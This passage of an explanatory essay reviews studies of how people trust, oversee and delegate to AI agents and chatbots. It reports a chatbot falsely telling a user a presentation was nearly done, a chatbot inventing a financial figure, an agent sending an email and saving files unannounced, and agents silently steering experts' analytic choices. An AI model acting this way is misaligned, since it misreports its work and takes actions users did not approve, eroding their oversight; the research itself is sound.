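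Better models are another possible cause. Nobody could have had 750 sessions by early October, so the most experienced users' sessions come disproportionately from the later months, when both the models and Claude Code had improved. A person who uses auto-approve more in January than in October may be responding sensibly to a better agent. Their trust would then have grown because the agent improved, rather than because they had used it more. Comparing new and experienced users of the same model in the same week would help to separate these two causes.

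People can also rely on an agent more because its mistakes would do them less harm. Of the 107 software practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 57% said they were more likely to grant one when they trusted the tool or its maker. More said they were likelier to do so when working in a controlled or isolated environment (82%) or when the access had clear limits (81%). One interviewee relied on backups and saved versions of the code to make mistakes recoverable. A backup makes a person less vulnerable, in Lee and See's sense, without changing their opinion of the agent.

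Approving requests also becomes a habit. When Anthropic changed Claude Code's default, it reported that reviewers approve nearly every permission request and notice less as the requests accumulate. A user who clicks "yes" without reading already relies on the agent about as much as one who has switched the requests off. The rise from 20% to 40% therefore probably overstates how much people's reliance changed, and may better reflect their patience with prompts. For this reason, Salerno and colleagues advise toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference.

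Even so, trust probably explains some of the rise. Two of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said they became more willing to grant permissions as they gained experience with particular agents or models. Of the people surveyed, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents while they work, which fits Anthropic's account of users who change how they supervise rather than stop supervising. The February data can't show how much of the increase is due to trust.

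Later data will be even harder to interpret, because on 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had fixed a different setting. A high rate of automatic approval now partly reflects Anthropic's decision. Auto mode also differs from approving everything, since an automated check reviews each action and blocks risky ones. Users who switch back to approving each step are more informative, because they have to act on their doubts.

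### When the model changes

Someone who has used an agent for hundreds of sessions has learned mostly about models that have been replaced or soon will be. The differences between models can be large, as in METR's pilot with Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.6, and they can be uneven across tasks. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", based mainly on information from Anthropic and one task, speeding up the training of a small language model. This is a reason to trust the newer model more with work that has a checkable answer, but little reason to trust it more with matters of judgement, where users may find it hard to tell whether they should have deferred to it.

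Long experience can make it harder to adjust to a new model, since under Biswas and colleagues' formula each new result is weighed against all the earlier ones. Suppose a user has seen an agent succeed on 60 of 100 jobs, and their company then replaces the model with one that succeeds 90% of the time. After nine successes in the next ten jobs, a user who treats the new model as the same system should expect a 63% success rate. A user who counts the old record as only ten jobs should expect 75%, which is much closer to the actual 90%.

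Users who give an old record too much weight can also miss a decline. If the old model succeeded 95% of the time and its successor succeeds only 60% of the time on the same kind of job, the first user would still expect a success rate of about 92% after ten jobs with the new model, and the second about 78%. Experienced users may also check the wrong places, because they have learned where the old model tended to go wrong and the new one may make different mistakes.

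A sensible response to a new model is to give the old record less weight and test the model on work whose answer is already known. The treasurer could give it last year's bank statements and compare its accounts with the ones the auditor approved. This would take little new explaining, because the treasurer could reuse the earlier explanation and would only have to keep the finished accounts out of the folder.

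## Everyday users who stay despite errors

A programmer can often check whether an agent has succeeded by running the code. Someone who asks a chatbot about a career or a relationship rarely gets such a clear result, and even an obvious failure may not stop them from using it. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 51 people in New York, Singapore and Berlin, which researchers at Google and the research firm Gemic conducted between April and June 2025. The main participants made short videos about three of their experiences with AI, and the researchers then interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work. Most people in the study mainly used ChatGPT.

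### The investor presentation

Rhonda (not her real name), a business owner in her thirties, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors at short notice. It agreed, and told her more than once that the work was nearly done. Ten hours before the meeting it failed to deliver, and she had to prepare the presentation herself. She wrote to the chatbot, "I just cannot do this with you right now."

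She kept using AI after the failed presentation, which mattered little to her compared with the benefits she described. She said AI had helped her recognise the signs of spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult, and that it had taken her from fulfilling 60% of her potential to more than 80%.

Sal, a medical student, asked a chatbot for investment advice and learned only after a long conversation that it had made up an important figure. He laughed it off, saying, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." Beacock and colleagues report that even serious errors had little effect on how much people used AI if they felt it had made them more capable.

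### Agency as a rival to trust

The researchers call this capability agency, which they define as the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world around you. Some people described practical gains. One man photographed a broken door and learned the name of the part he needed. Others said AI helped them organise their thoughts, calm down before making a decision, or deal with other people. A few felt better able to handle institutions, including a father who had learned enough about autism services to judge whether his son's clinicians were any good.

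Beacock and colleagues argue that these perceived gains explain continued use better than trust does. They say the usual theory assumes that people need a machine to be fairly reliable before they will keep using it, and that trust builds in stages, as Muir described. Their participants instead became enthusiastic quickly, and later errors did little to change their minds. The researchers also think participants were mainly judging themselves, asking how using AI made them feel and whether that feeling was worth having, rather than whether the machine deserved their trust.

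*The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) also finds trust theory incomplete, partly because an AI system with a memory, unlike a pump controller, changes in response to its user.

People with unpredictable lives tended to use AI for more things and to report larger gains. Angela, who had several jobs and had recently lost a parent, called her chatbot her "advisor" and "big sister", and credited it with reversing her prediabetes. Nathan, a teacher in Singapore with plenty of friends, used AI for lesson plans and proofreading and thought of it only as a tool.

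Self-confidence mattered too, though not quite as it did for the plant operators. Lila, who doubted her own abilities, would get stuck revising the same work email with ChatGPT and then blame herself for the wasted time. Teddy, a confident salesman, switched to another chatbot when ChatGPT got stuck. Unlike people who blame the system too readily and give up after one badly explained request, someone like Lila, who takes every failure as their own fault, will keep trying long after the system has reached its limits.

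One participant doesn't fit the theory well. Isaac, a young man in the semiconductor industry, often used AI, but only to look things up. He said it had not affected his sense of agency at all. He seems to have kept using it simply because it was useful.

### The people who had already left

The main participants all had to be daily users, so the study probably missed people who had stopped using AI because of a failure like Rhonda's. Comparisons of Anthropic's long-standing and new users have the same gap. Beacock and colleagues say they deliberately chose leading-edge adopters to study the effects of long use, and that their sample is not representative.

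In *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that about a quarter used chatbots every day, another quarter used them less often, and about half never did. In a YouGov (2026) poll the same month, 63% had used AI but only 23% used it regularly. Some of the 40% who had used it but didn't use it regularly may have given up after bad results, but others may just not need it often.

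Records that include people who stopped using AI would be better evidence. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 10,536 messages from 36 undergraduates between December 2022 and January 2024. Students used ChatGPT less in the week after it gave them wrong or inconsistent answers, yet those who received more such answers kept using it for longer overall. Ammari and colleagues read the conversations and found that students left after repeatedly failing to get an answer fixed, rather than when errors were frequent.

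This only weakly supports Beacock and colleagues. Heavy users receive more wrong answers because they ask more questions, which alone could make errors look like a reason to stay. An apology from ChatGPT was the strongest predictor of more use the following week. Ammari and colleagues think students find it rewarding when the system admits a mistake and fixes it. But ChatGPT typically apologised after a student had objected, so the students who received apologies may mostly be those who were already persistent.

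Not only enthusiasts put up with errors, since seeing more failures lowered people's bids only slightly in the experiment by Anthis and colleagues.

### When low trust is enough

Trust theory also has an answer to Rhonda and Sal. Lee and See never claimed that trust alone determines reliance, and Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, cite a framework in which motivation, difficulty and risk count alongside it. A person who doubts a system can still have good reason to use it when a success is worth a lot and a failure costs little. Using it is worthwhile if:

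p > l / (g + l)

Here p is the chance of a good result, g is what a good result gains, and l is what a bad one loses. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a good answer to an everyday question saves 20 minutes and a bad one wastes 10. The chatbot then needs to be right only a third of the time. For an investor presentation, a good result might save five hours, and a failure might do as much damage as losing 45 hours, so the chatbot has to succeed nine times out of ten. Someone who expects it to succeed 60% of the time should keep using it for everyday questions and make the presentation by hand.

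Rhonda said she would not stop using AI, but she may have sharply lost trust in it for one particular use and might not give it another deadline like that one. Teddy reasoned in nearly the same way when he said that a small chance of a wrong answer was "worth the risk" if the consequences were minor.

Sal's remark is also less of a problem for trust theory than it sounds. He said he had never trusted the chatbot, but he behaved like someone who relied on its answer, going through a long conversation about investments without noticing that a key figure was false.

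People can use AI more without trusting it more. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of 1,397 US adults, 51% had used AI to research a topic, up from 37% a year earlier. Only 21% thought they could trust information from AI most or almost all of the time, and that figure had hardly changed. But another 49% trusted it some of the time, which may be enough for someone who checks the important facts.

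Other people stay because they have no better option. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) describes people who used chatbots for emotional support while worrying about privacy and dependence. One asked a chatbot questions meant for friends "who just weren't available at the time". The paper warns against reading continued use as a sign of trust, and continued use shouldn't be read as a sign of perceived agency either. Angela said her chatbot had replaced a friend who "used to be my ChatGPT". She may have kept using it because it made her feel capable or because the friend was gone.

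Interviews can't separate these explanations. Researchers would have to measure trust, usefulness, perceived agency and the available alternatives when people first try a chatbot, and see which predicts who still uses it months later. It would also help to know whether the gains are real. Beacock and colleagues accept that some may be illusory, and the developers in METR's trial show how wrong people can be about what AI does for them. Some participants also had doubts. Travis, who was pleased with how AI helped him analyse data, caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum and worried that he was "getting dumb".

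### Actions that students wanted to approve

A chatbot's mistake usually does no harm until the user acts on it, but an agent can act by itself. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer, for five everyday tasks. All had used ChatGPT but had little experience with agents. After each task, they gave ratings from 1 to 5.

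| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students were fairly happy to let the agent search, compare and plan without asking. But OpenClaw also sent the email without showing it to them, and all 20 mentioned this when asked what had been risky or confusing. Eighteen wanted a preview. Submitting the wrong assignment could have been more serious than sending a clumsy email, but in the assignment task the agent only named a file, which the student could check before doing anything.

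Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for cases where people accept the quality of an agent's work but wish it had not acted without their approval. A milder case occurred during schedule planning, when eight students were surprised to find that the agent had saved a new file. One complained that it "failed to mention" this.

The term doesn't quite fit the email, because the agent's task was to send one. One student admitted having told it to send the email but still thought it should have stopped first, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context". The student had expected one more chance to notice what their instructions left out. A preview gives people that chance at the best time, since a missing fact is easier to spot in a finished email than to think of beforehand, and adding it takes almost no effort before the email is sent.

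The researchers suspect that students were wary because the email was irreversible and another person would see it. But they note that the tasks also differed in other ways and that everyone did them in the same order. The email also received the lowest rating for success, so some of the lost trust may have been a reaction to weaker work. Still, students didn't much mind the agent doing the other four tasks without approval. Asking before every task would have added four interruptions and might have taught them to click "yes" without reading, as many Claude Code users do.

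None of the students ruled out using such an agent, although 18 thought it riskier than a chatbot. Nine would use it only for low-risk personal tasks, and seven would use it for many everyday tasks.

### Rehearsing with simulated speakers

People may worry less about an agent's emails once they have seen it write a few dozen. In *DoubleAgents*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a system that schedules university seminars by emailing the speakers. The user can practise first with simulated speakers, who reply late, ask for a different date or want to speak by video. If a request falls outside the user's written rules, the agent stops and asks the user, then saves the answer as a new rule. It also learns from the user's edits to its drafts. The user therefore supplies much of the context while using the system.

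Ten people used the agent on two consecutive days, and their average rating of how much they relied on it rose from 4.90 to 5.75 out of 7. Their comfort with letting it draft emails, already high, rose from about 5.7 to nearly 6.8, and their comfort with letting it send emails unchecked rose from about 3 to 4.3. One participant said they would intervene more at first and, if the agent kept getting things right, let it "act on its own on my behalf more autonomously".

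Clarification emails, which ask a speaker to explain something unclear, were the exception. Participants did not become noticeably more comfortable with letting the agent send them unchecked, though a small increase might not show up among ten people. One participant explained that the plan and the rules usually don't cover such emails. A first invitation follows a template, but to write a good clarification email, the agent has to notice that something is missing and work out what to ask. The same ability would have spared its user a long explanation.

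Participants' growing comfort may not be calibrated trust, because the study had no comparison group and didn't test whether people relied on the agent only where it was good enough. One participant said they now skimmed the rest of the display because the agent "flags when it doesn't know". In a separate test on 100 messages, the component that decides what to flag was right 93% of the time. That is a good score, but a user who checks only the flagged messages won't catch the ones it should have flagged and didn't. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* relied in much the same way on an alarm that never sounded.

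After at least two hours of rehearsal each, two organisers used the system for real events, approving every action. One of them used it to invite 21 speakers to two seminar series. Her or his initial rehearsal comes to about six minutes per speaker, which seems reasonable when a single invitation can take several emails. But this organiser had to rehearse again because "real life is super complex", and insisted that the simulation "cannot be skipped".

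### Tasks people would rather keep

Some people don't want to hand over a task however well the agent does it. Wheeler and colleagues asked 289 US adults who had used AI how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do the whole task, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it). Each person rated nine of 45 tasks, one from each area of life. Travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37. Mental health and emotional support had the lowest average, 1.51, and 32% of answers in that area were "none".

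The researchers then estimated how these answers varied with other opinions, each measured on a five-point scale. People who trusted the agent one point more wanted 0.47 points more automation, on average. Among people who trusted the agent equally, those who worried one point more that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling wanted 0.08 points less. Wheeler and colleagues write that doing something yourself has "experiential value", which is lost even when an agent does the task perfectly.

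On these figures, trust matters much more than worry about fulfilment. Going from no worry to extreme worry lowers the desired automation by about 0.3 points, less than losing a single point of trust does. This fits poorly with the view that trust no longer explains how people treat AI, although the participants were imagining agents, not deciding whether to keep one. The study may also understate how much people value doing things themselves, because someone can enjoy cooking without believing that an AI that picks recipes would make their life duller.

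Quinnipiac University's poll came closer to separating unwillingness from distrust by asking people to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, while 81% wanted both and 14% wanted only the human. Wanting both can be sensible if the two make different mistakes, but the 14% chose the reader they had been asked to assume was less accurate. Some of them may not have believed the premise, and better accuracy would not change the minds of the rest.

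In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, six in ten Americans who never use chatbots said lack of interest was a major reason, ahead of privacy and accuracy. People who say they lack interest may have a low opinion of chatbots, or they may be content with how they do things now.

Under the usual definition, a treasurer who keeps doing a choir's accounts because they enjoy it is engaging in disuse if an agent could do the accounts well. But the treasurer isn't making an error, and a more reliable agent or an easier way to explain the job wouldn't change their mind. They might still gladly let the agent copy figures from the bank statements, since people who want to keep a task may not want to keep its dull parts.

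## Experts who adopt their agent's judgment

Many experts let a coding agent clean the data and write the code, but mean to keep the decisions about what to measure and what to recommend. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes this as the usual assumption about such work. Its experiment suggests that experts hand over many of those decisions too, often without mentioning it afterwards.

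### An agent with an opinion

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 people who practise causal inference, the part of statistics that estimates the effect of a policy or treatment. Each participant worked for about an hour with Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.8, on data about a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advice service that farms could choose to join. Participants had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend either offering it to every farm or closing it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3–4% before expanding the service.

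The work involved five decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists. An expert could defend either option in each.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Compare their levels, adjusting for other differences | Compare how much they changed over time |
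| Which farms the estimate covers | All members | Only farms in the service |
| How much each farm counts | In proportion to its production | The same as any other farm |
| What to recommend | Close the service | Offer it to every farm |

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, says the agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. No analyst suspected that someone had chosen the agent's opinions for it.

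On the first four decisions, the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. They would have agreed with it 50% of the time by chance, so the 86% includes people who would have made the same choice anyway. An option was 72 percentage points more popular when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured its rival, which is a better measure of the agent's influence. If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, the coin flip that set the agent's preference determined about 72% of these decisions. The analysts would have made the other 28% the same way regardless, and the agent agreed with about half of those, which brings the total to 86%.

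Analysts usually did little to challenge the agent. In 77% of decisions, it gave its opinion before the analyst had taken a side, and in 39% the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own opinion. When the agent argued against an opinion the analyst already held, the analyst switched sides 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed.

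People in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments turned against a forecasting model after seeing its errors. These analysts saw no such errors because neither option in a decision was wrong. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, neither their general trust in AI nor their research experience, education or self-rated expertise made a reliable difference to how much the agent swayed them.

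The analysts knew more about statistics than about farming, so an agronomist might have had a firmer view on whether to measure yield by land or by cost. Almost a third of the analysts had worked in analysis for two years or less. The researchers also registered their plan after 17 people had started, though that can hardly explain an effect of 72 points.

### The recommendation

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation, where its preferred option was 17 points more popular. If its preference had no effect, a gap at least that large would turn up about 7% of the time, so the result misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The test was also weaker, because each analyst made four analytical decisions but only one recommendation.

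Those 17 points reflect only the effect of the fifth coin flip. The other four could also affect the recommendation, because they influenced what the analyst measured and how, and therefore whether the estimate reached the board's threshold. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on those four decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This pattern was found afterwards among 50 people, so it may be partly due to chance. But if it is real, an expert who insists on making the final decision and leaves the earlier ones to the agent keeps less control than it seems.

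### What the analysts said afterwards

Analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately. Slightly more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

Someone who finds an agent's argument convincing can give it as their reason without saying where they heard it, as people do with arguments from colleagues and textbooks, so leaving out the agent isn't necessarily a sign of self-deception. Herdagdelen and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether analysts were persuaded or just went along. Still, most analysts would apparently have chosen the opposite option if the coin had landed the other way, and readers couldn't tell this from the analysts' written reasons.

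Experience may make people better at explaining their choices without making them better at knowing what caused those choices. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment that gave estate agents listings with manipulated asking prices. The prices influenced the estate agents' valuations as much as they influenced undergraduates' valuations. The students admitted this influence, but the estate agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgment.

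### Calibration without a correct answer

Checking whether trust is calibrated requires a way to judge whether the system's advice is right. As Herdagdelen and colleagues point out, research on overreliance usually counts how often people accept wrong advice or reject right advice. Nobody can do that for a choice between yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost. An analyst who always follows the agent would get the same score as one who never does, because neither has made a mistake.

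One possible replacement standard is whether people know when they have deferred. If an analyst writes "I had no view on weighting and took the agent's suggestion," the board can ask for a second opinion on that point, and the analyst can come back to it later. This standard doesn't require anyone to defer less, and a careless person could meet it by admitting that they deferred on everything. It would also need some judgment about which decisions people should think through themselves.

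Such awareness is also hard to test. The coin flips showed how much the agent swayed analysts as a group, but not whether it swayed a particular analyst, who may have preferred the agent's choice all along. Researchers could ask people for their opinion before the agent gives its own, but people who have just stated an opinion may defend it more firmly, which would change what the researchers are trying to measure.

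Another standard is whether the agent chooses as the person would have chosen, for the same reasons. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes an experiment based on this standard, in which participants met three AI advisers across eight everyday dilemmas. One adviser matched both the decision that a participant's values favoured and the reasons for it, another only the decision, and the third only the reasons. Participants then said which, if any, they would consult, allow to draft a message, or allow to act for them. The standard suits personal dilemmas better than the farm analysis. An analyst who has never thought about how to weight farms has no preference for the agent to match, and the board may care more about its own priorities than the analyst's.

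Before signing an analysis, Turner, a data scientist, wants to be able to explain why each choice fits the question and how the conclusions might change under the alternatives. An agent could check the second point by running every combination of choices. Four decisions with two options each give 16 possible analyses, which it could run quickly. If 15 of the 16 support the same recommendation, it matters little who chose the weighting. If they split evenly, the board should hear about it, however confident the analyst is.

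### When deferring makes sense

If both options are defensible, following the agent may be quite reasonable. The analyst has to choose somehow, and an hour spent deliberating over two good options could be better spent checking the code. The agent also seems to have improved the work. According to 凤凰网, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. Unless other differences between the analysts explain that gap, the improvement seems to outweigh the loss of some independence on four debatable points.

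An agent's usual preferences may not be eccentric. Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026) presents a paper by Serafin Grundl, who gave agents and economists the same causal-inference tasks. The two groups' median estimates were generally similar, and the economists produced more of the extreme estimates.

But two defensible options can still lead to different policies. Yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost measure different things, and the cooperative's members might care a great deal about which one the analyst used. And outside the experiment, the agent's preferences aren't random. When Herdagdelen and colleagues ran the agent without telling it what to favour, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

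If many analysts follow an agent with fixed preferences, their results will agree more often than their evidence warrants. Suppose two teams analyse the same data. If each settles the four analytical decisions by tossing coins, they will make the same four choices about 6% of the time. If both follow the same agent on 86% of decisions, that rises to 33%. A reader who thinks the teams are independent will see their agreement as confirmation. In a report on its survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, Anthropic raises a similar concern, that the way AI tends to analyse data could shape what people collectively believe about society.

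Grundl found considerable variation between runs of the same models, so agents may be less uniform on other tasks. Analysts have the strongest case for deferring to an agent when the decision makes little difference to the result, or when they report that the agent made the decision.

### Finished work that nobody understood

Experts who defer to an agent because both options are defensible also need to know that they are. Herdagdelen and colleagues designed their task so that both options were defensible, but in ordinary work an agent may present a bad option as smoothly as a good one.

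Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company work with a coding agent on a test from data-science job interviews. Five were data scientists, and the rest were designers, product managers and software engineers. They had 30 minutes to build a model to predict which employees would leave a company. As stated in the instructions, the data did not record who had left, so participants had to create a stand-in, such as a score for signs of disengagement.

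Without guidance, the agent usually built the stand-in from the same facts it then used to make predictions, which is like predicting who is tall from their height in inches. The model's measured accuracy was 90% or more, but it had learned nothing about who leaves. Of the 15 participants who got as far as a trained model, 11 submitted one with this flaw, and none of them noticed it.

The researchers scored each piece of work for completeness (whether it had all the required parts) and validity (whether it avoided basic errors of reasoning). The table groups participants by how they began.

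| How they began | People | Experts in data science | Completeness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted in the instructions | 9 | 33% | 82% | 51% |
| Asked the agent questions | 6 | 17% | 38% | 50% |
| Explored the data and broke up the task | 5 | 80% | 18% | 65% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that people who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The first finding is well supported for such a small study, but support for the second is weaker because the differences in validity are modest and four of the 11 flawed models came from experts. The time limit also exaggerates the conflict between finishing and checking, since real applicants had several days.

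Delegation was more clearly linked to understanding. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants what their model predicted, what it based its predictions on, and whether it had the flaw. The more closely people had directed the work, the better they answered. Two designers handed in complete work but couldn't answer any of the questions. An experienced data scientist answered them all but had completed only an eighth of the task. Expertise alone wasn't enough, because three of the eight experts also scored zero. One of them had passed the job to three further agents and ran out of time before reading the result.

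People were also poor judges of their own involvement. Before starting, they rated how closely they usually direct an agent, from 1 to 5, and the researchers later rated how closely they had directed it during the task. Seven of the 12 novices had overestimated their involvement, and none had underestimated it. Some experts overestimated theirs and others underestimated it. The self-ratings described their usual work, so some novices may have been more passive because the task was unfamiliar. People who trusted AI more were more confident in their results at the end, though their results were no better.

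So people can't use their confidence to judge when to check more carefully. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports the same problem among 36 people who oversaw agents. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more of the defects on some tasks than on others. They ran tests and inspected the output but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect.

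### What the user leaves unsaid

Suppose a former member leaves a choir £2,000, and the treasurer asks an agent for the year's accounts without mentioning the bequest. Counting the money as income gives the choir a surplus, while putting it in a reserve leaves a shortfall that may lead members to vote to raise subscriptions. Either treatment could be reasonable, and the treasurer has let the agent choose between them by not mentioning the bequest.

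The missing fact about the rehearsal hall payment led to an error that someone could eventually spot. With the bequest, however, every figure matches the bank statements, so checking for mistakes won't reveal that anyone made a decision. The treasurer accepts the accounts and learns that a short request works well. In the delegation formula, a full explanation is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a good enough result. A user who has no opinion about the bequest will accept the result either way, so sees no benefit in explaining more.

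Experts who keep the big decisions for themselves still have this problem, because they may delegate an important decision that looks minor. The weighting of the farms looks like a technical detail, but it was one of the four decisions that together predicted most of the recommendations.

People also can't list every choice in advance, because many come up only once the work has started. Turner suggests using an AGENTS.md file to tell the agent to point out its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. The user then doesn't have to foresee the choices.

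### Showing people what the agent decided

Users could also catch these decisions by watching the agent work, and many try. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, reports interviews with 12 people who use agents daily. Ten often watched for errors and wrong assumptions. One had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But watching often felt like a waste of time, and the agent's running notes were hard to follow. One person without a technical background had stopped trying to evaluate them and said, "I basically trust it."

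The researchers then built Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's window that lists decisions the agent made that the user's request didn't cover. When someone asks for a web page to organise a shared meal, for example, the agent may invent a formula for how many dishes the guests need. Sidecar lists the formula and shows the code. It also suggests features the user might want, and lets the user discuss them without disturbing the agent's work.

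Sixteen people made short videos or simple web tools from deliberately vague instructions, once with Sidecar and once without. With Sidecar, people noticed gaps in their requests that they would otherwise have found only in the finished product. They also felt more involved and considered more alternatives. They spent 13% of their waiting time on other browser tabs, compared with 35% without Sidecar.

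Reading the list didn't slow the agent, but in a typical wait of about 75 seconds it took up about 16 seconds that people would have spent on something else, such as email or a rest. People also reported a higher mental workload. They welcomed having to think about the task itself, but found it hard to work out what some suggestions meant and how they related to the agent's work, especially when the suggestions were about work several steps ahead. Pu and colleagues measured attention and opinions but did not grade the videos and web tools, so it isn't clear whether the extra effort improved them.

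Seeing an agent's decisions can also encourage people to delegate more. Researchers interviewed for *Atlas* (2026) all said they delegated more when they could see that an agent's decisions were relevant and productive. One complained that agents silently choose between options that are "a matter of taste". Another, whose agent sometimes set out the options with reasons, reported taking its top recommendation 80% of the time. That may reflect good judgment or the habit of approval that Claude Code users develop with permission requests, but the researcher at least knew there was a choice.

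Herdagdelen and colleagues propose that agents give the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before offering their own. Both would slow the work, and a user who had to form an opinion on every detail might as well do the job by hand. The researchers therefore advise teams to agree which decisions need a person's own judgment and to set aside time for them. For the choir, those decisions might include the bequest but not the order of the columns.
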